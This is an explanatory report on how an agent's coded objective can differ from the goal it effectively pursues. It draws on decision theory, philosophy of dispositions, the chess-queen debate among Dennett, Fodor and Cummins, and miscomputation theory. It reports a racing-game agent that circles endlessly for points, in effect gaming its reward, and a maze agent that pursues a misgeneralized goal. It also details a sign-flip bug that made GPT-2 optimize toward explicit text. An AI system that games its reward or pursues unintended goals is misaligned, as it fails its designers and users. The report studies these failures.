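# Explicitly Coded Objectives and the Goals an Agent Effectively Pursues

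## What a coded objective is and what it means to pursue a goal

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its programmer often gives it an objective, a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers call this a utility function. In machine learning, the more common form is a reward function, which scores the agent at each step. Either function may be a few lines of code that anyone with the program's source can read, including the agent if it can read its own files.

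An agent can run its coded objective exactly as written and still work toward something else, because the objective is only one of the things that determine its behaviour. For many simple programs, though, reading the objective is enough to know what the agent is after.

In this report, "coded objective" means the utility or reward function in an agent's program, as the executed code defines it, regardless of names, comments or what the programmer intended. If a function called "parcels delivered" actually counts doors opened, the coded objective is the number of doors opened.

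### An agent in four parts

A very simple agent is enough to show where a gap could open. It has an objective U, which gives a number for each outcome. It has a world model P, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a certain action. A planner compares the actions and picks one, and actuators (wheels, a gripper, commands sent to another program) carry it out. The planner follows one rule:

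choose the action a that maximizes Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where the sum runs over all outcomes o.

The sum is the action's expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents the rule as a theory of how people ought to choose when they are unsure what will happen. In the four-part agent, the rule is just a procedure the machine runs.

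The encyclopedia illustrates the rule with a walker and an umbrella, and the same numbers work for a delivery robot deciding whether to carry a rain cover. With the cover, the parcel stays dry in any weather but the robot carries extra weight, an outcome with a value of 5 under U. Without it, the load is light, and the outcome has a value of 10 if the parcel stays dry and 0 if it gets wet. In the world model, the chance of rain is 0.6.

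| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cover | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave the cover | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The robot takes the cover.

The robot's behavior can also change while U stays the same. If the world model puts the probability of rain at 0.3, leaving the cover has an expected utility of 7 and the robot leaves it. (The switch comes at 0.5.) If the forecast stays at 0.6 but the planner considers only the best outcome each action could bring, the robot also leaves the cover, since 10 is greater than 5. It would do the same with the probability of rain at 0.99, and an onlooker who assumed the planner was an ordinary one would then have to conclude that the robot valued a dry parcel under a cover at less than 0.1. If the robot has the original model and planner but a gripper too weak to lift the cover, the planner picks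 "take" and the robot rolls out without it.

So the same U is compatible with a robot that takes the cover and with several that don't. What the robot does depends on its policy, the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, and all four parts contribute to the policy. The three parts other than U can therefore lead to unexpected behaviour. A world model has to start from some prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before any evidence comes in, and an odd prior can produce odd choices even when the objective is sensible. The model or the planner may also be learned, which means its behaviour came from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by hand.

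The best action depends on the size of the numbers in U as well as the order in which they rank outcomes. The encyclopedia keeps the order of the three outcomes in the umbrella example but changes the utilities to 8, 4 and 2. With the probability of rain still at 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action has the highest expected utility. Two programs can therefore contain different utilities and still have the same objective for every choice they face.

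Confusing a utility function written into a program with the utility function of decision theory can make this whole subject look empty. Decision theorists today, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, mostly interpret utility as a measure of preference, so saying that one outcome has more utility for an agent than another just means that the agent prefers it. In this sense, an agent by definition prefers what its utility function ranks highest, because the function describes its preferences. A function in a program is text that a machine executes, and whether the machine's behaviour fits it is a question of fact.

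### Dispositions and goals

A single action does not determine what goal an agent is pursuing, just as U alone does not determine what the agent does. The robot above assigns 5 to a dry parcel under a cover and expects rain with probability 0.6. Suppose a second robot assigns that outcome 8 and expects rain with probability 0.3. Both take the cover this morning, the first because 5 is greater than 4 and the second because 8 is greater than 7, so an observer sees no difference. But if both had a forecast of 0.3, the first would leave the cover behind and the second would still take it. This difference in what they would do exists even if the first robot never receives that forecast.

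Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise. For example, a fragile glass has the disposition to shatter if something strikes it, even if nothing ever does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the triggering condition the stimulus and the response the manifestation. On the simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among others, a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

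That analysis has run into counterexamples, and two of them carry over to goals. A glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile, so the packing seems to mask the disposition without removing it. Something can also break when struck without being fragile. In an example of David Lewis's, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man nearby who hates styrofoam tears up any dish he hears. The dish would come apart if struck, but only because the man would tear it up. Some philosophers keep the simple analysis but specify the condition more carefully. They say the packed glass has only the disposition to break when struck *without its packing*. Whichever side is right, a claim about what something would do has to specify the circumstances. A robot that would deliver the parcel if its wheels were free is like the packed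 glass, while a toy car that reaches the kitchen every evening because a child pushes it there is more like the dish.

Dispositions are relevant to goals because ordinary claims about what people want already go beyond what they actually do. Someone who wants coffee walks down a street to a café. If roadworks closed that street, she would take another, and if the café had shut, she would look for a second one. If a colleague met her halfway with a full cup, she would probably turn round. A man out for exercise might follow the same route on an ordinary day, but he would accept the cup and keep walking. Since their actual paths are identical, we distinguish their goals by what each would do in other circumstances.

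William James made much the same point in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. He contrasts iron filings and bubbles with a lover and a frog, who keep a fixed end but vary their means of reaching it. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card covering its poles, but Romeo will find a way over or around a wall that separates him from Juliet. Bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, but a frog will explore until it finds its way down and out past the rim.

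This test needs care, because with enough ingenuity one can ascribe a goal to anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. One can define an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else, and the cap then scores perfectly in every situation. But this objective only restates the cap's behavior, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the cap will do. A goal worth ascribing has to be much shorter than a list of the things the system does, and it has to let us correctly predict what the system will do in situations not on the list.

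With that proviso, an agent's "effective goal" is what its behaviour is directed at across actual and counterfactual circumstances. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioral objective, which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Measuring an effective goal is harder, and researchers have proposed several formal methods for it.

### Intention, code and goal

The designer's intention, the coded objective and the effective goal can differ from one another. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws a similar distinction using a robot that moves mugs. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula in the program, which might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and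 penalize slowness or a mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the behaviour that people observe when the robot is running. An effective goal also includes what the robot would do in situations it never encounters.

Most of the well-known stories about misbehaving objectives concern the gap between what the designers intended and what they coded. Rudner and Toner retell one about a program that controlled a boat in a racing video game. The program learned that it could earn the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, and it never finished the race. The designers wanted a fast boat, but the scoring rule rewarded something else. The story shows no sign of a gap between the code and the program's goal, because the program pursued the points that the coded objective counted.

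An agent's effective goal can also differ from the coded objective when the code matches the designer's intention. In a thought experiment from Hubinger and colleagues, a programmer trains an agent on mazes with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which is exactly what the programmer wants. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the second agent may walk past a door to reach something red. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples of this from actual deep learning systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer may also write the wrong objective and then get a system that pursues neither that objective nor the intended one.

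The terms used in this literature can differ from those used here. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "intended objective" to mean the reward function an agent was trained on, which this report calls the coded objective, rather than what the designer had in mind.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in unfamiliar surroundings from one that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. A maze agent that spins in a corner gets no reward, but that doesn't mean its goal is to spin. To show that an agent's effective goal differs from its coded objective, one needs evidence that its behaviour is directed at a goal, for example that it finds its way round obstacles to the red object.

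The subject here is the gap between the coded objective and the effective goal. The designer's intention is relevant only where it helps explain how the gap arose. The maze agent may not be the most puzzling example, because its reward function shaped the agent during training, and the trained agent need not consult that function. In the four-part agent, the planner reads U before every action, so if that agent still steers toward something other than U, what happened in training will not be enough to explain why.

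### Explicit representation

It is tempting to say that U must be the four-part agent's goal because U is right there in the machine. To judge that, it helps to be exact about what "there" means. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a definition in his paper "Styles of Mental Representation", which Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes. According to Dennett, a system represents a piece of information explicitly if and only if it meets these conditions:

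- There actually exists in the system a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols from some language.
- The object is in the "functionally relevant place".
- The object has a semantics, that is, an interpretation under which it means something.
- The system has a mechanism for reading or parsing it.

The code for U passes because it exists as a pattern in the robot's memory, at the address where the planner looks for it, it has a definite meaning in the programming language, and the processor reads it. The same formula would fail if it were painted on the robot's lid, which nothing in the robot reads, or written in a comment, which the machine skips. Chandler notes that many people also want to exclude a neural network's connection weights, on the ground that whatever information they hold is not available to the system for further reasoning.

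The definition concerns information and where a system keeps it, and does not require that information to outweigh everything else that shapes behaviour. The robot whose planner considered only the best outcomes had U in the right place and read it each time, but it would still have left the cover at home in a near-certain downpour. Philosophers disagree about whether a system can have a goal that it does *not* represent explicitly, and Dennett thought it could.

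A system can also represent something explicitly without knowing it. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, observes that the human visual system processes a great deal of information that people can never bring to mind, so a representation in a system is not automatically one the system can access. An artificial agent might have better access, since a programmer could let it read its own source code. If the agent found U there and understood every line, it would know what one of its parts contains, but it is an open question whether it would also know what its goal is.

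## A chess program that brings its queen out early without being told to

Dennett's claim that a system can have a goal it does not explicitly represent owes much of its appeal to an anecdote about chess. He told it in a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* as "A Cure for the Common Code?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage in its entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. The designer of one chess program had criticised a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

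The queen is the most powerful piece in chess, and bringing it out in the first few moves is usually a mistake. The opponent can attack it with knights and pawns, which are worth much less, and gains time whenever the queen has to move away. So the designer was describing a weakness that nobody would write into a program on purpose.

Dennett's anecdote leaves out how the program worked. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), came up with several ways it might have.

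### How the queen gets out

Cummins first sets aside an explanation he finds boring, which is that a program may build a representation about queens as it runs even if its source code contains nothing about them. Suppose a rule makes the program set up, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the program will regularly store the goal "deploy the queen" in its memory. That goal would be explicit, even though it isn't in the source code. Showing that a program has no explicit goal of a certain kind therefore requires checking both its source code and what it writes into memory as it runs. Cummins assumes that Dennett's program never stores such a goal.

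In the mechanism he proposes instead, the programmer tries to keep the queen at home until it is needed. The program considers its pieces in order of value, starting with the least valuable, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it has found no acceptable move with a less valuable one. But the programmer designed the move-evaluation routine mainly for the middle game and endgame, and gave a lot of weight to aggressiveness. Aggressive moves are hard to make early on, so very few opening moves score well. The program finds no acceptable move with its less valuable pieces and gets to the queen much sooner than the programmer expected.

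In an invented example, each side has moved the pawn in front of its king forward two squares, and the program, playing White, moves next. It gives each move up to 3 points for position (controlling the centre or bringing out a knight or bishop), plus 3 points for each enemy piece, counting pawns, that the moved piece attacks from its new square. A move is acceptable if it scores at least 8. The program rejects any move that would let a less valuable enemy piece capture the moved piece. If no move is acceptable, it plays the highest-scoring move it hasn't rejected, choosing the less valuable piece if there is a tie.

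| Piece, in the order considered | Best move | Position | Enemy pieces attacked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | to d4 | 3 | 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Knight | to f3 | 3 | 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Bishop | to c4 | 3 | 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Rook | no legal move | | | |
| Queen | to h5 | 0 | 3 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

No pawn, knight or bishop can attack more than one enemy piece in this position, so none of their moves can score above 6. The queen attacks three pawns from h5, so the program moves it there. Black can then protect the centre pawn with a knight and start chasing the queen by attacking it with another pawn.

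Later in the game, the same rules do what the programmer wanted. The board is more open, and a knight may well attack two pieces at once, for a score of up to 9. The program then stops at the knight, even if a queen move would have scored 12.

The program's coded objective is its scoring rule, which includes nothing about bringing the queen out early and whose position points even favour the other pieces. The early queen move results from this rule combined with the planner's bar for an acceptable move, the planner's order of search, and the game's pawn structure, which makes early attacks scarce. If the bar were 6 instead of 8, the program would push its pawn to d4 and leave the queen where it was.

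Cummins calls this kind of information "control-implicit", meaning that it lies in the order in which a program does things. His example is a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be working, although the program has stored no statement saying so. Similarly, when the chess program reaches the queen, that step implies that no less valuable piece has an aggressive enough move.

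A tendency can also depend on things outside the program. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that give only left and right turns and the number of intersections to count. A driver can follow them to the house but can't work out from them alone where it is, because that also depends on the streets. In the chess example, the program has weak tactics for controlling the centre. Strong opponents learn to exploit them until the program can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Since good opponents respond to the program in similar ways, this happens in game after game. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal, though he still counts it as a flaw in the program.

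### Prediction and inner causes

Dennett thought the designer's way of talking was justified because it predicted what the program would do. A player facing the program doesn't have its source code, and probably couldn't run it in her head if she did. If she assumes that the program wants its queen out, she can prepare to attack the queen, and she will usually be right. People predict one another the same way, without knowing what is stored in anyone's brain. Dennett called the features such talk describes emergent "in an entirely innocent way", and he saw no reason to think that talk of human beliefs would correspond to psychology any more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people also reason in accordance with logical rules they don't explicitly represent.

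Dennett set out the view of design behind this in a later passage that Chandler quotes. He argued that a mechanism which is "wired up rationally" can do the sensible thing without having to find an inner state with a meaning, work out what follows from it and then draw up a plan.

Fodor wanted more from ordinary talk of beliefs and desires than successful prediction. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he argued that science could vindicate such talk, because there really are inner states that have meanings and cause behaviour. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, to want the queen out is to have an internal symbol that means "the queen is out" and that plays the role of a desire in producing action.

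Fodor limited the claim to what he called core cases, in which a belief or desire figures in the process that leads to a decision. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few had a sentence to that effect stored in their heads before someone brought it up. Fodor could accept that they had believed it all along in a derivative sense, because the belief had played no part in anything they did. Chandler reports that Fodor compared this with water. People used to call all sorts of liquids water, until chemists found that the H2O in them was what quenched thirst. Pure samples then became the core cases, and the rest were water in a looser sense.

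Fodor's theory is consistent with the chess anecdote because it requires a system to represent the things it consults, but not every rule that describes how it operates. The chess program consults its representation of the board, and perhaps some rules about how pieces move. It never consults a rule about getting the queen out early, so the theory does not predict that the program contains one. The designer's remark may be useful, but it doesn't identify a cause of the program's moves.

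Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone can have several reasons that would each justify an action and yet act on only one of them, and that the obvious way to identify that one is to ask which caused the action. This is a good reason to care about causes, since a prediction that holds under all the reasons can't show which one the person acted on. Judging by prediction also seems to attribute mental states to too many things. Kepler's laws predict the motion of the planets very well, but nobody thinks the planets know them. Fodor can explain why not, because no state that represents the laws helps to move a planet. Someone who relies on predictive success alone needs a different explanation.

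Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, replied that Fodor had not shown that the usefulness of talking about beliefs and desires implies inner states of the kind he describes. Dennett noted that even the most radical critics of beliefs and desires accept that such talk predicts behaviour. In his first chapter, Fodor falls back on suggesting that people don't know how to give it up and so had better try to keep it. Dennett was willing to adopt this approach as a research strategy. He observed that biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as discrete expressions written in DNA, even if the mismatches they later found suggest that there are no genes in quite that sense.

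He also asked what Fodor would say about inner states that have meanings and cause behaviour but don't much resemble beliefs or desires. The scores in the toy program seem to be states of this kind. "Queen to h5: 9" is a stored item with a meaning, and it helps cause the move, but it is very different from a desire to get the queen out.

Cummins takes a position between the two. He agrees with Dennett that it can be useful and correct to describe a system in terms of information it doesn't represent anywhere. But he thinks Dennett is too relaxed about how such descriptions relate to what the system does represent, and he refuses to call the information a belief. He holds that a belief must at least be represented in the running system, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to assessment against evidence.

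He holds to this even if the programmer writes the rule into the program as "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". The programmer certainly believed that the queen should come out early. The program just carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, and so has a disposition to deploy its queen early. The text of the rule may be on a disk inside the machine, but the interpreter (the software that runs the program) reads it there. The chess program has no access to the rule and can't reason about it. Likewise, a program that merely runs a scoring function has no access to the function and can't reason about it, although it uses the scores the function returns as data.

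### Desires without a stored symbol

Chandler looks to biological function for a basis for these attributions that doesn't require an inner symbol but is more than a convenience for making predictions. On his account, an organism tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, but no inner state that plays the role of a desire in producing the behaviour.

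His example is a fungus that preys on roundworms. When a worm rubs against its inner surface, the fungus forms a small loop that strangles the worm. People readily say the fungus does this because it wants to kill and eat the worm. The only relevant state inside the fungus registers the contact, and nothing inside it represents a dead worm. But the loop has a function, because fungi that strangled worms in the past got food that way, which is why fungi still do it.

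The appeal to function excludes the planets, since no process of selection favoured planets that obeyed Kepler's laws. It also lets Chandler answer Davidson, because even if a behaviour has many useful effects, its function is the one that explains why the behaviour exists. Function also supplies a standard for malfunction, which will be needed to discuss a reward with the wrong sign. Chandler also argues that beliefs and desires are never inner states, even when a symbol is present. He compares the symbol to lead filling a creature's pouch, which makes the creature tend to sink but is not itself the tendency to sink.

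Chandler says that the chess program wants to get its queen out, because he thinks its designer built it to do that. In Cummins's story, the designer was trying to keep the queen from coming out early. So if Cummins's mechanism is right, Chandler's definition implies that the program doesn't want to get its queen out.

Suppose a second programmer likes early queen attacks and chooses the same search order, weights and bar to get them. Her program would tacitly desire to bring its queen out and the first would not, even though both would play the same move in every position. This distinction isn't absurd if we talk about desires to explain why a program was built the way it was, but it doesn't help an opponent, who would have to play both programs the same way.

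Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), objects to making desires depend on history, because people explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. In his view, what an animal wants depends on what it does and would do, just as an effective goal does. By that standard, the two chess programs have the same goal.

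### Blocking the queen's path

If bringing its queen out early is one of the program's goals, the program should find another way to do it when the usual way is blocked, like the coffee drinker whose street is closed. There is no reason to expect this if the early queen move is a side effect.

The idea behind this test is close to what Bennett calls the unity condition. He asks when we can legitimately explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants, given that chemistry could in principle explain each movement on its own. He answers that the explanation has to bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover all the facts, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Saying so does add something when an animal responds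 to various smells and sounds by running, swimming or climbing, and all these episodes have in common is that each is a way of getting food. Bennett thinks the condition can be met to different degrees, but that thermostats don't meet it at all.

To run the test on the toy program, we can add a black knight on f6, from where it could capture a queen on h5, and change nothing else. The program now rejects moving its queen to h5, the move it chose before. It can still bring the queen out safely to e2 or f3, but those moves score 0 and 3. Since no move in the position reaches 8, the program plays the highest-scoring one available, pawn to d4, which scores 6, and leaves the queen on its starting square.

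The program's choice of a pawn move is evidence against its having the goal of getting the queen out, even though it looks only a single move ahead. A lack of foresight could explain the choice if getting the queen out took preparation, but both alternatives were legal moves that the program had already scored.

The test also works in the other direction. In an opening where a knight can attack two pawns and also gets full marks for position, the knight scores 9 and the program moves it, even if h5 is free. The program fairly consistently attacks things, using the least valuable piece that can attack enough of them. Bennett uses a similar method on an animal that snaps at flies and occasionally at bits of bark blown past by the wind. If the animal also catches flies in other ways, and ignores bark the rest of the time, then it was after flies and the bark was a mistake. By the same reasoning,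 the toy program is after attacks, which its scoring rule does mention, and it brings the queen out early because the queen is usually the piece that can make them in the opening.

So the program's disposition to bring its queen out early in ordinary openings is a side effect of how it chooses moves, not a tacit goal.

In Cummins's version where opponents draw the queen out, blocking one route would lead the *opponent* to look for another, which supports his remark about whose goal it is. The version that sets up a goal at run time might well find a way around an obstacle, because it has a goal for a planner to work on. But if the players exchanged queens, the same rule would make it try to deploy a rook. Its more basic goal is to deploy its best piece, which is the queen while it has one.

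A written instruction to deploy the queen doesn't guarantee flexibility. Cummins describes two systems for repairing appliances. One contains the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". The other has the goal of starting the appliance and the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to work out that it should check the plug. The first is faster, but only the second has what it needs to work out an alternative if the plug is out of reach. A chess program with the bare instruction "queen to h5" would be like the first system, and would have no basis for choosing another move when a knight guarded h5.

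The designer's remark is still useful in ordinary games, where the opponent can expect an early queen and chase it. But predictions based on it fail when the position is unusual enough, while someone who knew the search order and the scores could predict the program's moves there too. Dennett seems to accept that this matters. Bennett quotes him as saying that confirming "a much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, and complains only that Dennett never made this an official part of his theory. Later writers have turned Dennett's approach into numerical measures of how goal-directed a system is.

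If the program in the anecdote worked the way Cummins imagined, it is a weak counterexample to Fodor. A better one would be a program that had no symbol for getting the queen out but still got it out by whatever route was open. It would play the queen to f3 when a knight guarded h5, move a pawn when its own pawns were in the way, and accept somewhat worse positions to get the queen out. Someone could then predict its moves in positions nobody had seen it play by assuming that it wants its queen out, and the program would have a tacit goal.

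Such a program is possible in principle. It could contain many separate mechanisms, each suited to one kind of obstacle and none representing the outcome they all tend to produce. It would be a strange coincidence if they all happened to favour the same outcome, and an observer who thought it was a coincidence would have no reason to expect the pattern to continue in new positions. Bennett gives two other possible explanations for such a pattern in animals. Evolution may have kept the mechanisms because of what they jointly achieve, or the individual may have learned from experience which movements work. History then matters again, but as a reason to expect the animal to keep behaving as if it had the goal, not as part of what it is to have the goal. Fodor could still call the goal derivative. According to Chandler, Fodor is betting that a mature cognitive science will find inner representations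 behind beliefs and desires, and a chess program like this one would be evidence that, at least for machines, flexible pursuit of a goal doesn't require them.

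## A reward with the wrong sign

The chess program seemed to pursue an outcome for which it contained no symbol. A program can also contain an accurate measure of what its designers want, use it at every step, and still work towards the opposite because of a misplaced minus sign.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report a case like this from their work at OpenAI. They wanted GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next), to continue book passages cheerfully. Hired labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, on these choices to give higher scores to the kind of text people preferred. They then adjusted the language model by trial and error until its continuations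 scored well.

A model trained on such a score alone soon stops writing English. In one of their tests without any further constraint, the continuations filled up with fragments like "These These These" and "easily easily easily". To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying too far from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives the continuation probability π(y | x), and the original model gives it ρ(y | x). The penalty is large when the model in training is much more likely than the original to write the continuation, and β scales the penalty. The average of the log term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

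### Two flips

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and so the text stayed fluent. That is puzzling at first, because reversing a penalty on strange text ought to turn it into a bonus. Their account makes sense if the first flip reversed the whole of R, penalty included, and the second turned the penalty back round. They don't write out the algebra, but on this reading there are three versions of the reward to compare:

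- the intended reward, r − β × KL
- the intended reward with everything reversed, −r + β × KL
- the reward after both flips, −r − β × KL

An invented example shows how much the second flip matters. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of about one half to a cheerful continuation, the same to a grim one, and one in a million to a line of gibberish. The reward model scores them 2, −2 and 0, and β is 1. Under the intended reward, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), a formula that Ziegler and colleagues use to check their results. After both flips, the same formula holds with −r in place of r. If the whole reward is reversed instead, the best policy puts all its probability on the continuation with the highest value of −r − β log ρ. That value is about −1.3 for the cheerful text, 2.7 for the grim text and 13.8 for the gibberish.

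| Continuation | Score r | Intended reward | Everything reversed | After both flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Grim | −2 | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Gibberish | 0 | almost 0% | 100% | almost 0% |

With two signs flipped, the model still wrote good English but optimized for the worst text it could produce. A single flip would have broken the model, and the damage would have been obvious from one line of output.

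The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reward model therefore gave such text its lowest scores, which the bug turned into the highest rewards. The language model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggest that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, could have prevented this by letting any labeller halt the training.

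The main model in the paper had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and one incident from 2019 is no evidence of how often such bugs get into present systems. The case is still useful because the reward model kept ranking texts as the researchers had hoped, and the reversal came entirely from how the rest of the code used the rankings.

### Which part is the objective

The delivery robot from the first section can have a simpler form of the same fault. Its objective U is what the designer wanted, and its world model is accurate. But the programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than" in the planner, so the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected utility.

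This robot does the reverse of the original, leaving the cover behind when rain is likely and taking it when rain is unlikely. If there is a pond nearby and driving through it would certainly soak the parcel, that action has an expected utility of 0 and the robot takes it. If the pond is fenced off, the robot will find a puddle or a leaking gutter, provided its world model covers such things. The chess program lacked this kind of flexibility when a knight guarded its square. The robot's effective goal is low U, so anyone defining a numerical measure of goal-directedness has to decide whether acting to lower U counts as being directed by U.

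The robot's *coded* objective is less obvious. The function U alone is one candidate, though it only assigns numbers to outcomes, and nothing in it makes 10 better than 0. Choosing the action with the lowest average U is the same as choosing the one with the highest average −U, so a programmer could write the same robot either way. Engineers often write a cost function and have the program minimize it. If someone renamed U "cost" and changed nothing else, the code would look correct to a reader who didn't know what the robot was for.

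The name is a second, worse candidate, because it is good evidence of what a programmer intended but poor evidence of what the machine does. For example, Ziegler and colleagues fit their reward model using a formula they call the loss, which is normally a quantity to minimize. As printed, though, the formula is the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. This average goes up as the model improves, so either they maximized their loss or they left a minus sign out of the formula.

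The third candidate is the function together with the code that uses it. This gives a sensible answer for the robot, whose coded objective would be −U. But it is unclear how much of the surrounding code to include. If the whole planner is part of the objective, then the chess program's search order was part of its objective too, and so was the first section's rule of considering only the best outcome of each action. If the world model is included as well, the coded objective becomes another name for the policy. This definition would make it impossible for any program to depart from its coded objective.

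It is simpler to say that the coded objective is U and that the planner works against it. One could reasonably expand the objective to include just enough code to determine whether the program raises or lowers U, but this would change little about how to describe the case. On the simpler usage, how to classify the OpenAI bug depends on where the stray minus sign was. If it was in the code that calculated the reward, the coded objective was reversed and the training followed it faithfully, so the case belongs with the racing boat as a gap between intention and code. If it was in the code that used the reward for training, the gap was between the objective and what the system pursued. The output would be the same in both cases.

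The location does matter to someone who reads the code. A reader who understands the file containing U completely but reads nothing else will get the robot's goal backwards. This is a problem for the idea that an explicit representation with the right causal role is a goal, because U meets all of Dennett's conditions for explicit representation and helps to cause every move the robot makes. Fodor could answer that U plays the role of an aversion in this robot, not a desire. That seems right, but one can learn it only by looking at what the planner does with U, since studying U alone wouldn't reveal it.

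### Whether the machine makes a mistake

Something has clearly gone wrong, but philosophers of computing disagree about whether the robot itself has made an error. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that abstract computing machines are by definition incapable of errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to operate as built. In 2013 Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero built on his distinction between these errors and errors of design, for which someone else is responsible. They argued that a computing system can itself make only errors of functioning.

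The misdirected planner is an error of design. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) trace such errors through the stages of making a program, from the specification and the algorithm to the code and the physical machine. Their example is a program that computes the factorial of n, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, by multiplying n by the factorial of n − 1, and so on down to 0, where it returns 1. One mistake they mention is adding instead of multiplying. Given 4, the program would then return 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11 instead of 24. It would do so every time on every working computer, and someone who wanted one more than the sum of the first n numbers could use it unchanged. A well-designed screwdriver can wear out, but Floridi and colleagues think software cannot fail in that way. They say badly designed software may work "correctly for the unintended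 design", as the robot does when it reliably finds the worst action.

Gualtiero Piccinini is more willing to say that the machine errs. On his theory, a physical computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute. A mechanism's function is what it is for, which in an artifact depends on the goals of its designers or users. A mechanism can fail to fulfil its function, so a computer can miscompute. Piccinini lists several standards for judging whether it has, including the designer's intentions, the blueprint, what the manufacturer actually built, and correct programming and use. The robot fails by the standards of the designer's intentions and correct programming, but not by the standard of what was actually built.

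Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, accepts that machines can miscompute but thinks Piccinini has explained only half of it. To miscompute, a machine has to carry out one computation when it should have carried out another. A computer with a broken battery also fails to do what it should, but it isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing anything. A theory of miscomputation therefore has to cover both what a faulty machine is computing, which Tucker calls its actual function, and what it should compute, which he calls its proper function.

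Tucker argues that one cannot find a faulty machine's actual function by describing the machine in terms that suit a working one. For example, suppose a device is meant to treat anything up to 3 volts as a 0 and anything above 5 volts as a 1, and to return 0 when both inputs are 1. A damaged copy treats everything up to 6 volts alike. When it receives 6 volts on both inputs, it puts out 3 volts. In the designer's terms, it has received two 1s and correctly returned a 0. But that description hides the fact that the device no longer treats 6 volts differently from 3. Tucker concludes that the actual function depends only on how the device is organized, while the proper function depends on things outside it, such as a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history. The robot's actual function is to find the minimum, but its proper function is to find the maximum, so on Tucker's account it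 miscomputes.

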